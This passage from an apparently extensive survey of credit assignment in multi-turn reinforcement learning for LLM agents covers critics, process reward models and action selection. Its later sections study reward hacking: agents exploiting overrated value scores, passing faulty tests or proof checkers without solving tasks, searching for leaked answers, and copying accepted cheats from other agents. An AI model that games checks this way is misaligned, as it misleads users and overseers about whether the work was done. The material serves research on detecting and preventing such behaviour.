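| GRPO | 84.1% | 93.8% | 42.5% | 45.7% |
| GiGPO | 85.8% | 97.0% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| PROVER | 90.8% | 98.3% | 47.7% | 47.9% |

GiGPO's advantage over GRPO shrinks to 2 or 3 points on ALFWorld, and on WebShop the larger model scores nearly 5 points lower with GiGPO than with GRPO. These figures are averages over repeated evaluations, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

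PROVER, Jung and colleagues' method, uses a separate language model to compare successful and failed attempts and pick out a few turns that may have decided the outcome. The software then restores the environment to its state before and after those turns and runs eight new continuations from each point. If the agent succeeds more often from the later point, the difference becomes a bonus for those turns.

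PROVER restores the situation instead of looking for similar ones, so it avoids GiGPO's problem with different histories. But eight continuations give only a rough estimate. When the agent succeeds about half the time, the difference has a standard error of about 0.25, so a useless segment will sometimes earn a bonus by chance. Giving GRPO the same number of extra attempts did not help, so PROVER's gains don't come from additional experience alone.

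### What multi-turn training improves

A higher success rate could mean that the agent chooses better actions throughout or that it recovers better from bad ones. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tried to find out which. They used Qwen3 models on four main tasks: FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes), DeepCoder-MT (writing programs and revising them after tests), BFCL (calling software tools) and InterCode-SQL (querying databases). They compared each model before and after training with GRPO and varied the number of turns it was allowed.

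The table gives the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts. Zhu and colleagues propose BudgetMix, a change to the training.

| Task and turns allowed | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, all 70 turns | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| FrozenLake, a quarter | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT, all 10 turns | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
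| DeepCoder-MT, a quarter | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| BFCL, all 24 turns | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| BFCL, a quarter | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| InterCode-SQL, all 10 turns | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| InterCode-SQL, a quarter | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |

GRPO helped on every task when the model had its full number of turns, but on none when it had a quarter of them. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but both models still scored far below the achievable maximum.

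Zhu and colleagues then compared single actions. They collected situations from episodes of both models and had each model propose 16 actions in every situation. On FrozenLake, they scored each action by its exact value, assuming perfect play afterwards. On DeepCoder-MT, they scored it by the share of tests that the program passed. The trained model's actions scored higher on average in only 42.8% of situations on FrozenLake and 46.8% on DeepCoder-MT.

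The result reversed when both models faced a situation that a bad action had made worse. The trained model then chose better in 65.7% of cases on FrozenLake and 67.3% on DeepCoder-MT. It also went on to succeed more often, in 51.3% of cases against 38.6% on FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% on DeepCoder-MT. On BFCL, it corrected a failed tool call at the next step 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% before training.

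Uniform credit may contribute to this pattern. If an agent makes a mistake, recovers and succeeds, GRPO reinforces the mistake along with the recovery, and a slow success gets the same reward as a quick one. However, the step scores can undervalue useful steps. A program that fails most tests can still reveal what is wrong, and a cautious move can be wise for an agent that won't play perfectly afterwards.

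Crediting single steps fixed the problem only where states recur. With a quarter of the turns, GiGPO raised FrozenLake performance to 38.4%, well above the untrained model, but it reached only 28.8% on DeepCoder-MT because two attempts rarely contain the same program.

BudgetMix varies the turn limit during training without changing how credit is assigned. For each group of attempts, it picks a limit between 10% and 100% of the maximum and tells the model the limit. An attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward, so the agent can't always rely on having enough turns to fix a mistake. Across both model sizes and three training methods, including GiGPO, BudgetMix added an average of 7.5 points when the agent was allowed a quarter of the maximum turns and about 1 point when it was allowed all of them.

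## Learned critics and process reward models

GRPO does not use a value model. Other methods train one, called a critic, to predict the outcome of an unfinished episode. Changes in its predictions show which steps helped. A critic usually predicts the state value V, while a process reward model scores actions, as the action value Q does.

### From predictions to step rewards

To train a critic, researchers let the agent play many episodes. Each point in an episode gives one training example, which pairs the text up to that point with the return that followed, so nobody has to label individual steps. The critic is usually a language model that outputs a number, and training moves its predictions closer to the returns.

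Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.4 on a page of search results, 0.7 once the agent has opened a suitable shirt and 0.1 once it has chosen the wrong size. The agent then buys the shirt and earns 0. The credit for each step starts from the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the change in the prediction:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

With γ = 1, the errors are +0.3, −0.6 and −0.1. Some actions only pay off several steps later, so most methods also count later errors, with shrinking weights:

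A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² δ_(t+2) + …

This is generalized advantage estimation, or GAE. The designer picks λ, between 0 and 1:

| Action | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | +0.3 | −0.03 | −0.4 |
| Choose the wrong size | −0.6 | −0.65 | −0.7 |
| Buy | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

At λ = 0, the agent gets credit for opening the right item even though the episode failed, but only because the critic's predictions were sensible. At λ = 1, the later predictions cancel out, and the credit is the actual return minus the prediction made before the action. A lower λ therefore makes the credit depend more on the critic's predictions. PPO, a standard training method that limits how much each update can change the policy, normally uses a critic in this way.

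A critic can predict after every token or only after every turn. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains a critic on whole turns and a policy on tokens, using the critic's advantage for a turn as the reward for the text in it. Credit then has to propagate back over a few turns instead of hundreds of tokens. In the paper's analysis, the worst-case error of a token-level critic is γ√L times that of a turn-level critic, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. For γ = 0.95 and L = 64, this factor is about 7.6.

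ArCHer can reuse old episodes, which PPO discards. In a game of Twenty Questions, it needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a score that took PPO more than 100,000. On WebShop, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, outperformed GPT-3.5 after training with ArCHer, even though GPT-3.5 had an expert-written prompt.

### The three stages of AgentPRM

Choudhury's AgentPRM collects experience, trains the scoring model and trains the policy in separate steps. Both models are 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, and the initial policy has already been trained by imitation on ALFWorld.

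In the first stage, the policy plays many episodes, with several attempts at each task. For every state and action, the software averages the discounted returns of all the attempts that passed through that pair. Suppose that three attempts at heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet begin identically, and that each then takes the mug from the shelf. With γ = 0.9, their returns might be:

| Attempt | What followed | Return |
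|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success, with a reward of 1 four steps later | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 |
| 2 | Success, with a reward of 1 six steps later | 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531 |
| 3 | Failure | 0 |

The target for taking the mug is the average, (0.656 + 0.531 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.40. The software then scales all targets to between 0 and 1.

The state is the whole history of the episode, so two attempts share a state only if their histories up to that point are identical. This is rare after the first few steps, so many targets are the return of a single attempt. These targets are noisy, and the scoring model has to smooth them out by learning from similar situations.

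In the second stage, the scoring model learns to predict the targets. Its loss for a target Q̂ and a prediction Q is

−[Q̂ log Q + (1 − Q̂) log(1 − Q)]

This loss is smallest when the prediction equals the target. For the target of 0.4, the loss is about 0.67 at a prediction of 0.4 and 1.42 at a prediction of 0.9.

The third stage trains the policy to maximize

average score − β × KL(new policy, previous policy)

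Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ, and β sets the penalty for this difference. The penalty matters because the scoring model learned from the previous policy's episodes, and its scores may be wrong in situations that a very different policy would reach. In this stage, the policy writes alternative responses to recorded situations instead of playing new episodes. The scoring model ranks these responses, and training makes the better one more likely.

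The new policy then plays more episodes, and the cycle starts again. Choudhury tested each policy on 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld games, both on its own and with the scoring model choosing the best of 16 responses at every turn:

| Policy | Success, policy alone | Success, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After iteration 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After iteration 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
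| After iteration 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

The last iteration's gain of only three games could be chance, but the gain across all three iterations is far too large for that. Within an iteration, success stopped rising once the policy began to exploit errors in the scores, which the next section covers.

Two further experiments suggest that the first iteration was slow because the policy tried too few good actions. With the same scoring model, success peaked at 82% instead of 73.9% when half of the training situations came from an expert's episodes, and at 84% when the policy was prompted to explore different strategies.

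Noise in the scores can also make the policy worse. In a run with only 10,000 episodes, the policy's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury stabilized training by mixing the targets with advantages estimated from 70,000 episodes of another, moderately good policy. The trained agent reached 82% success, although the other policy reached only 65%.

### Other definitions of a good step

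AgentPRM defines a good step as one after which the current policy tends to succeed. This requires a checker that determines whether an episode succeeded.

InversePRM, from the same paper, needs demonstrations instead of a checker. Its definition of a good step is one that is more typical of the expert than of the learner. The scoring model assigns a score Q to each action, and the implied reward for a step is

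Q(s, a) − γQ(s', a')

where s' is the next state and a' is what the current policy would do there. Training raises this difference for the expert's steps and lowers it for the learner's. If both take a certain step equally often, the two effects balance and the step earns about zero. A good step that the expert never takes looks like a mistake.

With 10,000 demonstrations from an expert program that succeeded 91.0% of the time, InversePRM reached 82.8% success after one iteration and 86.6% after two. Plain imitation of the same demonstrations reached 63.4%. Choudhury attributes the gap to InversePRM practising in the environment, whereas an imitator doesn't learn to recover when it leaves the expert's path. InversePRM also beat AgentPRM's 73.9% after one iteration, but it had an expert to learn from.

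A checklist gives a third definition, which Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, apply to web tasks. Web-Shepherd first turns the user's request into a list of subgoals. For each proposed action, it writes a short assessment and then estimates, for every subgoal, the probabilities of the answers "Yes", "In Progress" and "No". The score is the average over the subgoals of

P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)

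Suppose there are three subgoals. The first has probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "In Progress", the second 0.2 and 0.6, and the third 0 and 0.1. They contribute 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, so the action scores 0.5. An action therefore scores well if it appears to advance the checklist, whether or not it makes success more likely.

Web-Shepherd learned from about 40,000 comparisons between a human expert's action and an alternative proposed by a model. GPT-4o wrote the checklists. Kim and colleagues used a simple rule to filter out alternatives that were also valid, but the rule can't catch all of them.

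The scores can contain errors that a return would eventually correct. Web-Shepherd sometimes gave a low score to scrolling down, even though the next screen would have shown the information the agent needed. It also wrote checklists that required the agent to use a filter on websites without one. An agent can also succeed without completing every subgoal, as in the MiRA experiments.

An agent's own judgments can also define the reward, as in Self-Guide. Wang and colleagues found that such judgments did not transfer reliably when a model learned them in advance from recorded data. They worked better when they improved together with the policy.

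### Choosing the best of several actions

Choosing the highest-scored of several proposed actions, as in the best-of-16 tests, can improve an agent without changing its weights. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024), Zhai, Yang and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter model to choose actions for larger models. They explored many continuations of each WebShop task and trained the small model to prefer actions on the best path over the worst alternatives. Using it to choose actions roughly doubled the performance of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. *Best-of-Q* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that also see images, with three candidate actions per step.

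The gain from using a scorer to choose among candidates depends on both the candidates and the scorer. If each of five independent candidates has a 20% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%. A perfect scorer would therefore pick a correct one 67% of the time, and a random scorer 20% of the time.

Kim and colleagues show how much the scorer matters. They tested 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, with five candidates per step:

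| Scorer | Success with GPT-4o-mini as the agent | Success with GPT-4o as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64% | 31.52% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.24% | 26.67% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.55% | 39.39% |

As a critic, GPT-4o-mini barely improved its own success rate as an agent and lowered the stronger agent's. Without a checklist, it lowered its own success rate to 15.75%. These results cover only using scores to choose actions, because Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning with Web-Shepherd's scores to future work.

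Beam search keeps several unfinished episodes at once. At each step, it extends every episode with several possible actions and keeps the extended episodes with the highest scores. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a different method from Choudhury's of the same name, trained a scorer for this purpose. The scorer learns both the value of each action ("promise") and the change in value from one action to the next ("progress"). On 100 WebShop tasks with a 3-billion-parameter agent, the success rate rose from 61.0% when the search kept two episodes and tried two actions for each to 76.0% when it kept eight episodes and tried eight actions for each.

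A wider search can also lower the success rate. When Xi and colleagues used a model trained only to judge final outcomes, a smaller agent's success rate fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the search widened. Picking the highest of many scores tends to select overestimates, as with Rememberer's stored values.

Beam search needs an environment that can branch in the middle of an episode. Branching is easy in a simulated shop, but Kim and colleagues point out that an agent can't book a flight eight times and get refunds for the bookings it doesn't want. Choosing among proposed actions avoids this problem because the agent carries out only the one it chooses.

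### Good predictions and poor rankings

All of these uses require the model to rank actions correctly, which is harder than predicting returns well on average. Suppose two actions in an easy task have values of 0.95 and 0.85, and two actions in a hard task have values of 0.15 and 0.05. A critic that predicts 0.9 for both actions in the easy task and 0.1 for both in the hard one explains 98% of the variance in the values but does not rank the actions within either task.

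Liu and colleagues tested how well PPO critics rank actions on ALFWorld and WebShop. They stopped episodes at various points, had the agent propose several actions, and played out each one repeatedly, using its average return as a reference value. They then checked how often the critic put two actions in the same order as the reference values.

The critic's ranking got worse with distance from the end of the episode and was close to chance for the farthest third of decisions. Explained variance, the share of variation in returns that the predictions capture, also fell. Ranking improved unsteadily during training.

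Noise in the references probably accounts for part of the decline, because early actions often differ little in value. If two actions lead to success 50% and 55% of the time, and the researchers play out each one 16 times, even a perfect critic would agree with the measured order only about 60% of the time.

*VinePPO* (2024), an earlier study of mathematics problems, used much more precise reference values, obtained by playing out each candidate 256 times. It found that for most of training the critic was near chance at picking the best of five next steps, even though its explained variance was 0.7 to 0.9, which would normally suggest a good one.

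In that study, however, the critic's average error grew towards the end of the solution. This doesn't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues, who used a different measure. Near the end, most attempts have either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, so the true values vary widely. A critic with the same average error therefore explains a larger share of the variation. The tasks also differ, so the two studies don't settle where critics are least accurate.

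A language model can rank actions poorly even when it has the information to rank them well. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear readout of three models' internal activations to tell which of two WebShop product clicks was better. They estimated the reference value of each click from 40 continuations. The readout was right in 80% to 84% of the situations tested, while the models' own choices were right in only about half. In 39.8% to 43.9% of situations, the readout identified the better click but the model preferred the worse one.

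Part of this success may come from matching words, since word overlap between the product and the request was already a strong guide. But the readout also had better training data than a normal critic, because it was trained on direct comparisons between actions, whereas a PPO critic is trained only on what followed the action the agent took.

### A separate prediction of success

SCALE, Liu and colleagues' remedy, gives the critic a second output that predicts the probability that the agent will complete the whole task. The basic credit for a step is the change in this probability. SCALE combines the changes over later steps as GAE does, but without discounting, and replaces the last prediction with the actual result.

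The difference is clearest with partial credit. In the earlier sneaker example, buying a near miss earns a reward of 0.75, while continuing to search earns 0.70 on average and succeeds 60% of the time. For an agent that would otherwise keep searching, buying has a return advantage of +0.05 but lowers the probability of success by 0.6. If only success is rewarded and γ = 1, the two outputs predict the same thing, and the second can help only by making learning easier.

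SCALE adds the success credit to the usual advantage:

total = return advantage + β × c × success advantage

The weight c, between 0 and 1, measures how reliable the success predictions are. It is the product of the predictions' explained variance and a term comparing their mean squared error (the Brier score) with that of always guessing the average success rate.

Suppose half of the episodes succeed, so the constant guess has a Brier score of 0.25. If the critic has a score of 0.15 and its predictions aren't too high or too low on average, both numbers are 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4, so c is 0.16. If the critic does no better than the constant guess, c is zero and training uses only the return advantage.

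Both numbers measure overall accuracy, not ranking. A critic that can tell easy tasks from hard ones but not good actions from bad ones could still get a high weight, so the safeguard doesn't directly test for the failure Liu and colleagues found.

SCALE nevertheless did well. These are the success rates of a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs:

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
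|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.4% | 24.0% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 49.1% | 66.1% |
| Best alternative | 94.5% | 64.3% | 79.7% |
| SCALE | 97.4% | 66.5% | 83.8% |

The gains over the best alternative are 2.2 to 4.1 points, and 1.5 to 2.0 points for a smaller model. The ScienceWorld figures define success loosely, so an episode that ran out of steps with a score above zero can count as a success.

In tests with another model on the tool-use tasks of BFCL, SCALE scored 51.75. Its score fell to 48.00 without the reliability weight and to 43.25 without the success output. Plain PPO scored 36.25. Without the success output, SCALE should be close to plain PPO, so part of its lead seems to have another cause, which the paper doesn't explain.

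### Learning from one attempt per task

Unlike GRPO, a critic can also assign credit from a single attempt at a task, which may be all an agent gets in live interactions. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains a critic and updates the policy from single attempts. The critic was unstable at first, so the researchers had to freeze some of its parameters and pretrain it on a large amount of data. *Li²SAO* (2026) builds on this method and identifies the errors of a critic without this pretraining as the main difficulty.

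*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) also learns from single attempts but uses no critic. It limits the influence of long failed attempts, which could otherwise dominate training. Training without a critic avoids a critic's errors and the work of preparing one, but it leaves no critic predictions to use in assigning credit to individual steps.

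## How agents exploit value models and reward definitions

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for two different failures. The first is an estimation error, in which an agent learns to choose actions that a value model scores highly but that earn little reward. The second is a specification error, in which the agent learns to earn the reward without doing the task. In both cases the score or reward keeps rising while the agent gets no better at the task, but the remedies differ, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

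### A WebShop example of each failure

Suppose a user asks for a red cotton shirt in size M for under 30 dollars. A seller's title lists a dozen colours and sizes, including red and M, but the page offers only blue in size L. A value model may predict a reward of 0.95 for buying this shirt because it has learned that titles containing the words of the request usually lead to a good purchase. The checker gives only 0.5, because the shirt matches the request in material and price but not in colour or size.

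The short-sleeved T-shirt described earlier, which earned the full reward on a request for long sleeves, is an example of a specification error. A value model that predicts 1 for this purchase predicts the reward correctly, even though the shirt does not meet the request.

| Purchase | Value model's prediction (invented) | Checker's reward | Customer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue shirt in size L | 0.95 | 0.5 | Wrong shirt |
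| Short-sleeved T-shirt | 1 | 1 | Wrong shirt |

Comparing the predictions with the customer's verdicts would show that something is wrong in both cases, but not what. The checker's reward separates them:

prediction − true worth = (prediction − reward) + (reward − true worth)

The first bracket is the estimation error, which anyone who can run the environment can measure. The second is the specification error, and measuring it requires a judgment from a source other than the checker, such as a person. For steps before the purchase, the comparison needs the average reward over many continuations.

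### AgentPRM's falling success rate

Choudhury observed an estimation error while training an agent on ALFWorld, the household text game. The value model had been trained on 10,000 rollouts, or recorded episodes, and the policy then trained on the model's scores. After about 400 training steps, the share of games the agent won began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the scores on validation data kept rising.

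Success here means that ALFWorld's checker accepted the result, so the gap is between the value model and the checker. The experiment can't show whether the checker was right.

If the test used the same 134 games as the main results, the decline is about 16 games, or 2.3 standard errors assuming the two measurements are independent. The decline was measured in one training run. In another run with 10,000 rollouts, mentioned earlier, success fell to 32% and then recovered, so the timing and size of such a decline probably vary a lot between runs.

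Choudhury suggests two possible causes. The policy may drift too far from the episodes the value model learned from, or the value model may have learned from too few episodes. To test the second, Choudhury announces a comparison between 10,000 and 70,000 rollouts, but reports the score and the success rate together only for 10,000. The curves for 70,000 show only the success rate, and they come from a test of two ways to train the value model, which performed about equally well. It therefore remains open whether the additional data prevents the decline.

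Choudhury also tried to detect the problem without measuring success, by training several value models on different parts of the data. If the agent exploits an error that only one model makes, the other models should disagree with that model. But the scores of all the models rose during training.

The paper doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that the models shared their mistakes, since they all learned from episodes of the same policy and so lacked the same situations. If the shared part of the error has variance s² and each model's own part has variance e², the average of k models has an error variance of

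s² + e²/k

Adding models reduces only the second term. Disagreement between the models also reflects only e², so they can agree closely and all be wrong. Choudhury doesn't report whether the models' disagreement on individual actions grew. That disagreement might have been a better warning than the average score.

### Why training finds overestimates

A value model can be accurate on average and still be easy to exploit. Suppose that one action in a hundred has a score of 0.95 but is really worth 0.1, and that the model scores all other actions correctly at 0.7. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely:

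| | Share of the overrated action | Average score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| After training | 60% | 0.85 | 0.34 |

On the old policy's episodes, the model's average error is less than 0.01, so a test on those episodes would hardly reveal the problem. Training then multiplies how often the agent takes the one action the model overestimates. An equally large underestimate would do less visible damage, because the agent would avoid a good action that it already rarely took.

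The problem also grows as the agent improves. Suppose true values and errors vary independently among the available actions, with variances v² and e², and both follow a normal distribution. When an action scores above average, the share of its lead that is real is, on average,

v² / (v² + e²)

Early in training, good and bad actions differ a lot in value. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the value model's errors have one of 0.1, 90% of the top-scoring action's estimated lead over the average is real. Once the agent has dropped its bad actions, the true values of the rest may have a standard deviation of only 0.05. Then only 20% of the lead is real, and further training mostly selects for actions that the value model overrates.

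An agent that can't collect new episodes is especially vulnerable to errors in its value model, because it never gets to see an overrated action fail. In the ArCHer paper, Zhou and colleagues trained a Twenty Questions agent entirely on recorded games. Without a constraint keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour, its average return quickly collapsed to −20, the lowest possible, while plain imitation of the recordings reached −16.8. They attribute the collapse to actions outside the data, whose values the critic could not estimate.

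### Why a better value model can make matters worse

If the reward is wrong, errors in the value model can accidentally keep the agent on the intended task. Suppose the shopping agent has found the short-sleeved T-shirt, which the checker will reward with 1. If it keeps searching, it has an 80% chance of finding a long-sleeved shirt that also earns 1, and otherwise it gets nothing.

A poor value model might score the short-sleeved shirt at 0.6, so the agent keeps searching and satisfies the customer 80% of the time. An accurate model scores it at 1, so the agent buys it. The average reward rises from 0.8 to 1, but the share of satisfied customers falls from 80% to zero.

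An accurate value model also passes the credit back to earlier steps. If certain search queries tend to bring up products with misleading hidden attributes, the model will assign those queries a high value, and the agent will learn to use them. More rollouts make this credit more precise.

A more accurate value model still helps the agent do the task when no loophole earns more reward than doing the task as intended. The harm from greater accuracy depends on how many tasks have such a loophole and how readily agents find it.

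### How many tasks have a loophole

Agents have earned credit on some benchmarks without doing any useful work. Besides the idle agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. On KernelBench, where the task is to write fast code for graphics processors, gaps in the tests inflated the measured rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

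Finding subtler loopholes takes more effort. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) audited 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks by instructing three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to pass each task's checker without solving the task. The models could not see the checker's code. The checkers accepted 4,848 attempts, of which a language model judged about three quarters to be hacks and the rest honest solutions. The models hacked 409 of the tasks (22%) at least once.

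The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and confirmed a hack in every one, though with a sample that small, the true share of false alarms could still be as high as about 6%. The 22% is a lower bound on the share of tasks with a loophole, because other attackers might find more. It doesn't measure how often agents cheat when nobody asks them to.

### How often agents cheat unprompted

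*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often tool-using agents exploit such opportunities and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models completed 86.2% and 88.5% of the tasks, so they did well without using exploits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints instead of meeting them, especially on harder versions.

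*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning, which had an exploit rate of 0.6%. The comparison suggests that training on rewards encourages cheating, but it covers only one family of models. The survey also warns against pooling rates from different studies. A rate means little without the number of runs, the opportunities the agent had to cheat, the rule for what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed.

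Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested that last point on programming problems the models had not seen before. The environment contained no leaked answers, but nearly every model searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems, and many of the searches became more elaborate as they went on. Gui argues that the models acquired this habit during training, in environments where answers did leak. That is plausible, but testing the models after training can't establish how they acquired it.

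Counting only successful exploits would miss agents that try to cheat and fail. If the checker withstands every attempt, the measured cheating rate is zero, even if the agent spends most of its steps looking for a way around the task.

Judging whether an agent cheated is error-prone. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids this problem by building known loopholes into text games, so that software can record with certainty whether an agent used one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extends the method to command-line tasks and uses it to test whether instructions can prevent exploits, including ones the instructions don't mention. The method reliably detects the use of planted loopholes, but not of those the designers overlooked.

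### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work, so one agent's exploit can spread to the others. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by writing code to fit it.

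In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

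Once the record contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table shows the share of agents that cheated:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
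| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

These agents had fixed weights, and no value model scored their actions. The "accepted" label played a role similar to a high stored value in Rememberer's memory, since it marked an action that had worked before. But in one experiment, 74 of 84 agents copied a cheat without the label, compared with 81 of 84 with it, so a working example seems to be most of what an agent needs.

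That helps explain why rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, but mainly when the system had not yet accepted a cheat. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat in the record was unlabelled, and 82% if the system had accepted it.

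Some of the cheating carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On one programming problem, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. The experiments don't show how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

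At least one case involved a weakness that nobody had planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026) reports that one agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found a weakness in the proof checker that let unproven statements pass. The agent saved the discovery in its memory as a breakthrough. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for useful techniques and found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems.

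### What reading trajectories revealed about ArCHer

Zhou and colleagues looked for exploitation by reading what their trained agents had done. In Guess My City, the agent must identify a hidden city by asking questions, which a small language model answers. The agent learned to get that model to reveal the city's name. This is a specification error, because the agent received the reward for a correct guess however it obtained the name. Zhou and colleagues replaced any answer containing the name with a fixed refusal.

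The patch removed that exploit but not the underlying weakness. Some later conversations still degenerated into garbled, repeated questions, which the answering model answered unreliably. In Twenty Questions, the successful games looked mostly natural, but some failed ones contained pointless repetition.

The WebShop trajectories also looked realistic. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the environment, which accepts only valid commands. That rules out garbled text, but an agent can still search, click and buy normally while choosing a short-sleeved shirt for a customer who wants long sleeves. A reader has to compare each purchase with the request to find this kind of exploit.

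### What each remedy can fix

The remedies fall on different sides of the distinction between the two errors:

| Remedy | Value model wrong about the reward | Reward wrong about the task |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on fresh rollouts | Corrects it | Can make it worse |
| Staying near the previous policy | Limits it | Slows it down |
| Weighting by reliability | Limits it | Does not detect it |
| Stricter reward | Does not address it | Corrects some cases |
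| Held-out success checks | Reveal it | Reveal it only if the check is independent |
| Human audits | Reveal it if compared with the scores | Reveal it |

**Retraining on fresh rollouts.** When the policy exploits an overrated action, new episodes contain many examples of that action failing, and a value model trained on them gives it a lower score. In Choudhury's main run, success levelled off within each iteration and rose again after retraining. No comparison run kept the old value model for the same number of steps, although the fall from 82% to 70% suggests that success might have dropped in such a run. Each round of retraining requires another 10,000 episodes. If the checker is wrong, training on those episodes makes the value model predict the wrong reward more accurately.

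**Staying near the previous policy.** A penalty for changing the policy keeps the agent in situations like those the value model was trained on. The clearest evidence comes from the offline Twenty Questions experiment, where the return under one objective had collapsed to −20. Adding an imitation term to that objective raised the return to −15.3, and a method that imitates recorded actions in proportion to their estimated advantage reached −14.1.

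But Choudhury's policy also trained with such a penalty, and its success rate still fell. A stronger penalty would have limited useful changes too. The penalty applies only to changes since the previous round, so the agent can still change a lot over several rounds. If the previous policy already exploits the checker, keeping the new policy close to it preserves the exploit.

SCALE, the method of Liu and colleagues, gives its success predictions less weight when they are inaccurate. Removing this weighting lowered the AppWorld score from 49.12 to 45.83, a loss similar to the one on BFCL reported earlier. Using only one of the two accuracy measures gave 47.04 or 47.81, depending on the measure. The weighting applies only to the added success credit, so it does not reduce the effect of the ordinary critic's errors on the policy.

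As a related precaution, ArCHer trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. This helps when only one critic overrates an action, but not when both do, and Zhou and colleagues did not test its effect separately. Neither method can detect a specification error. SCALE compares its predictions with the benchmark's own verdicts, so a critic that correctly predicts that an exploit will succeed counts as reliable.

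A stricter reward formula gives less credit for near misses, and Wang and colleagues mostly got higher success rates with one in ShopSimulator. But it doesn't help if the underlying facts are wrong. The short-sleeved T-shirt met every requirement on the checker's list, so it would get a reward of 1 under the strict formula too.

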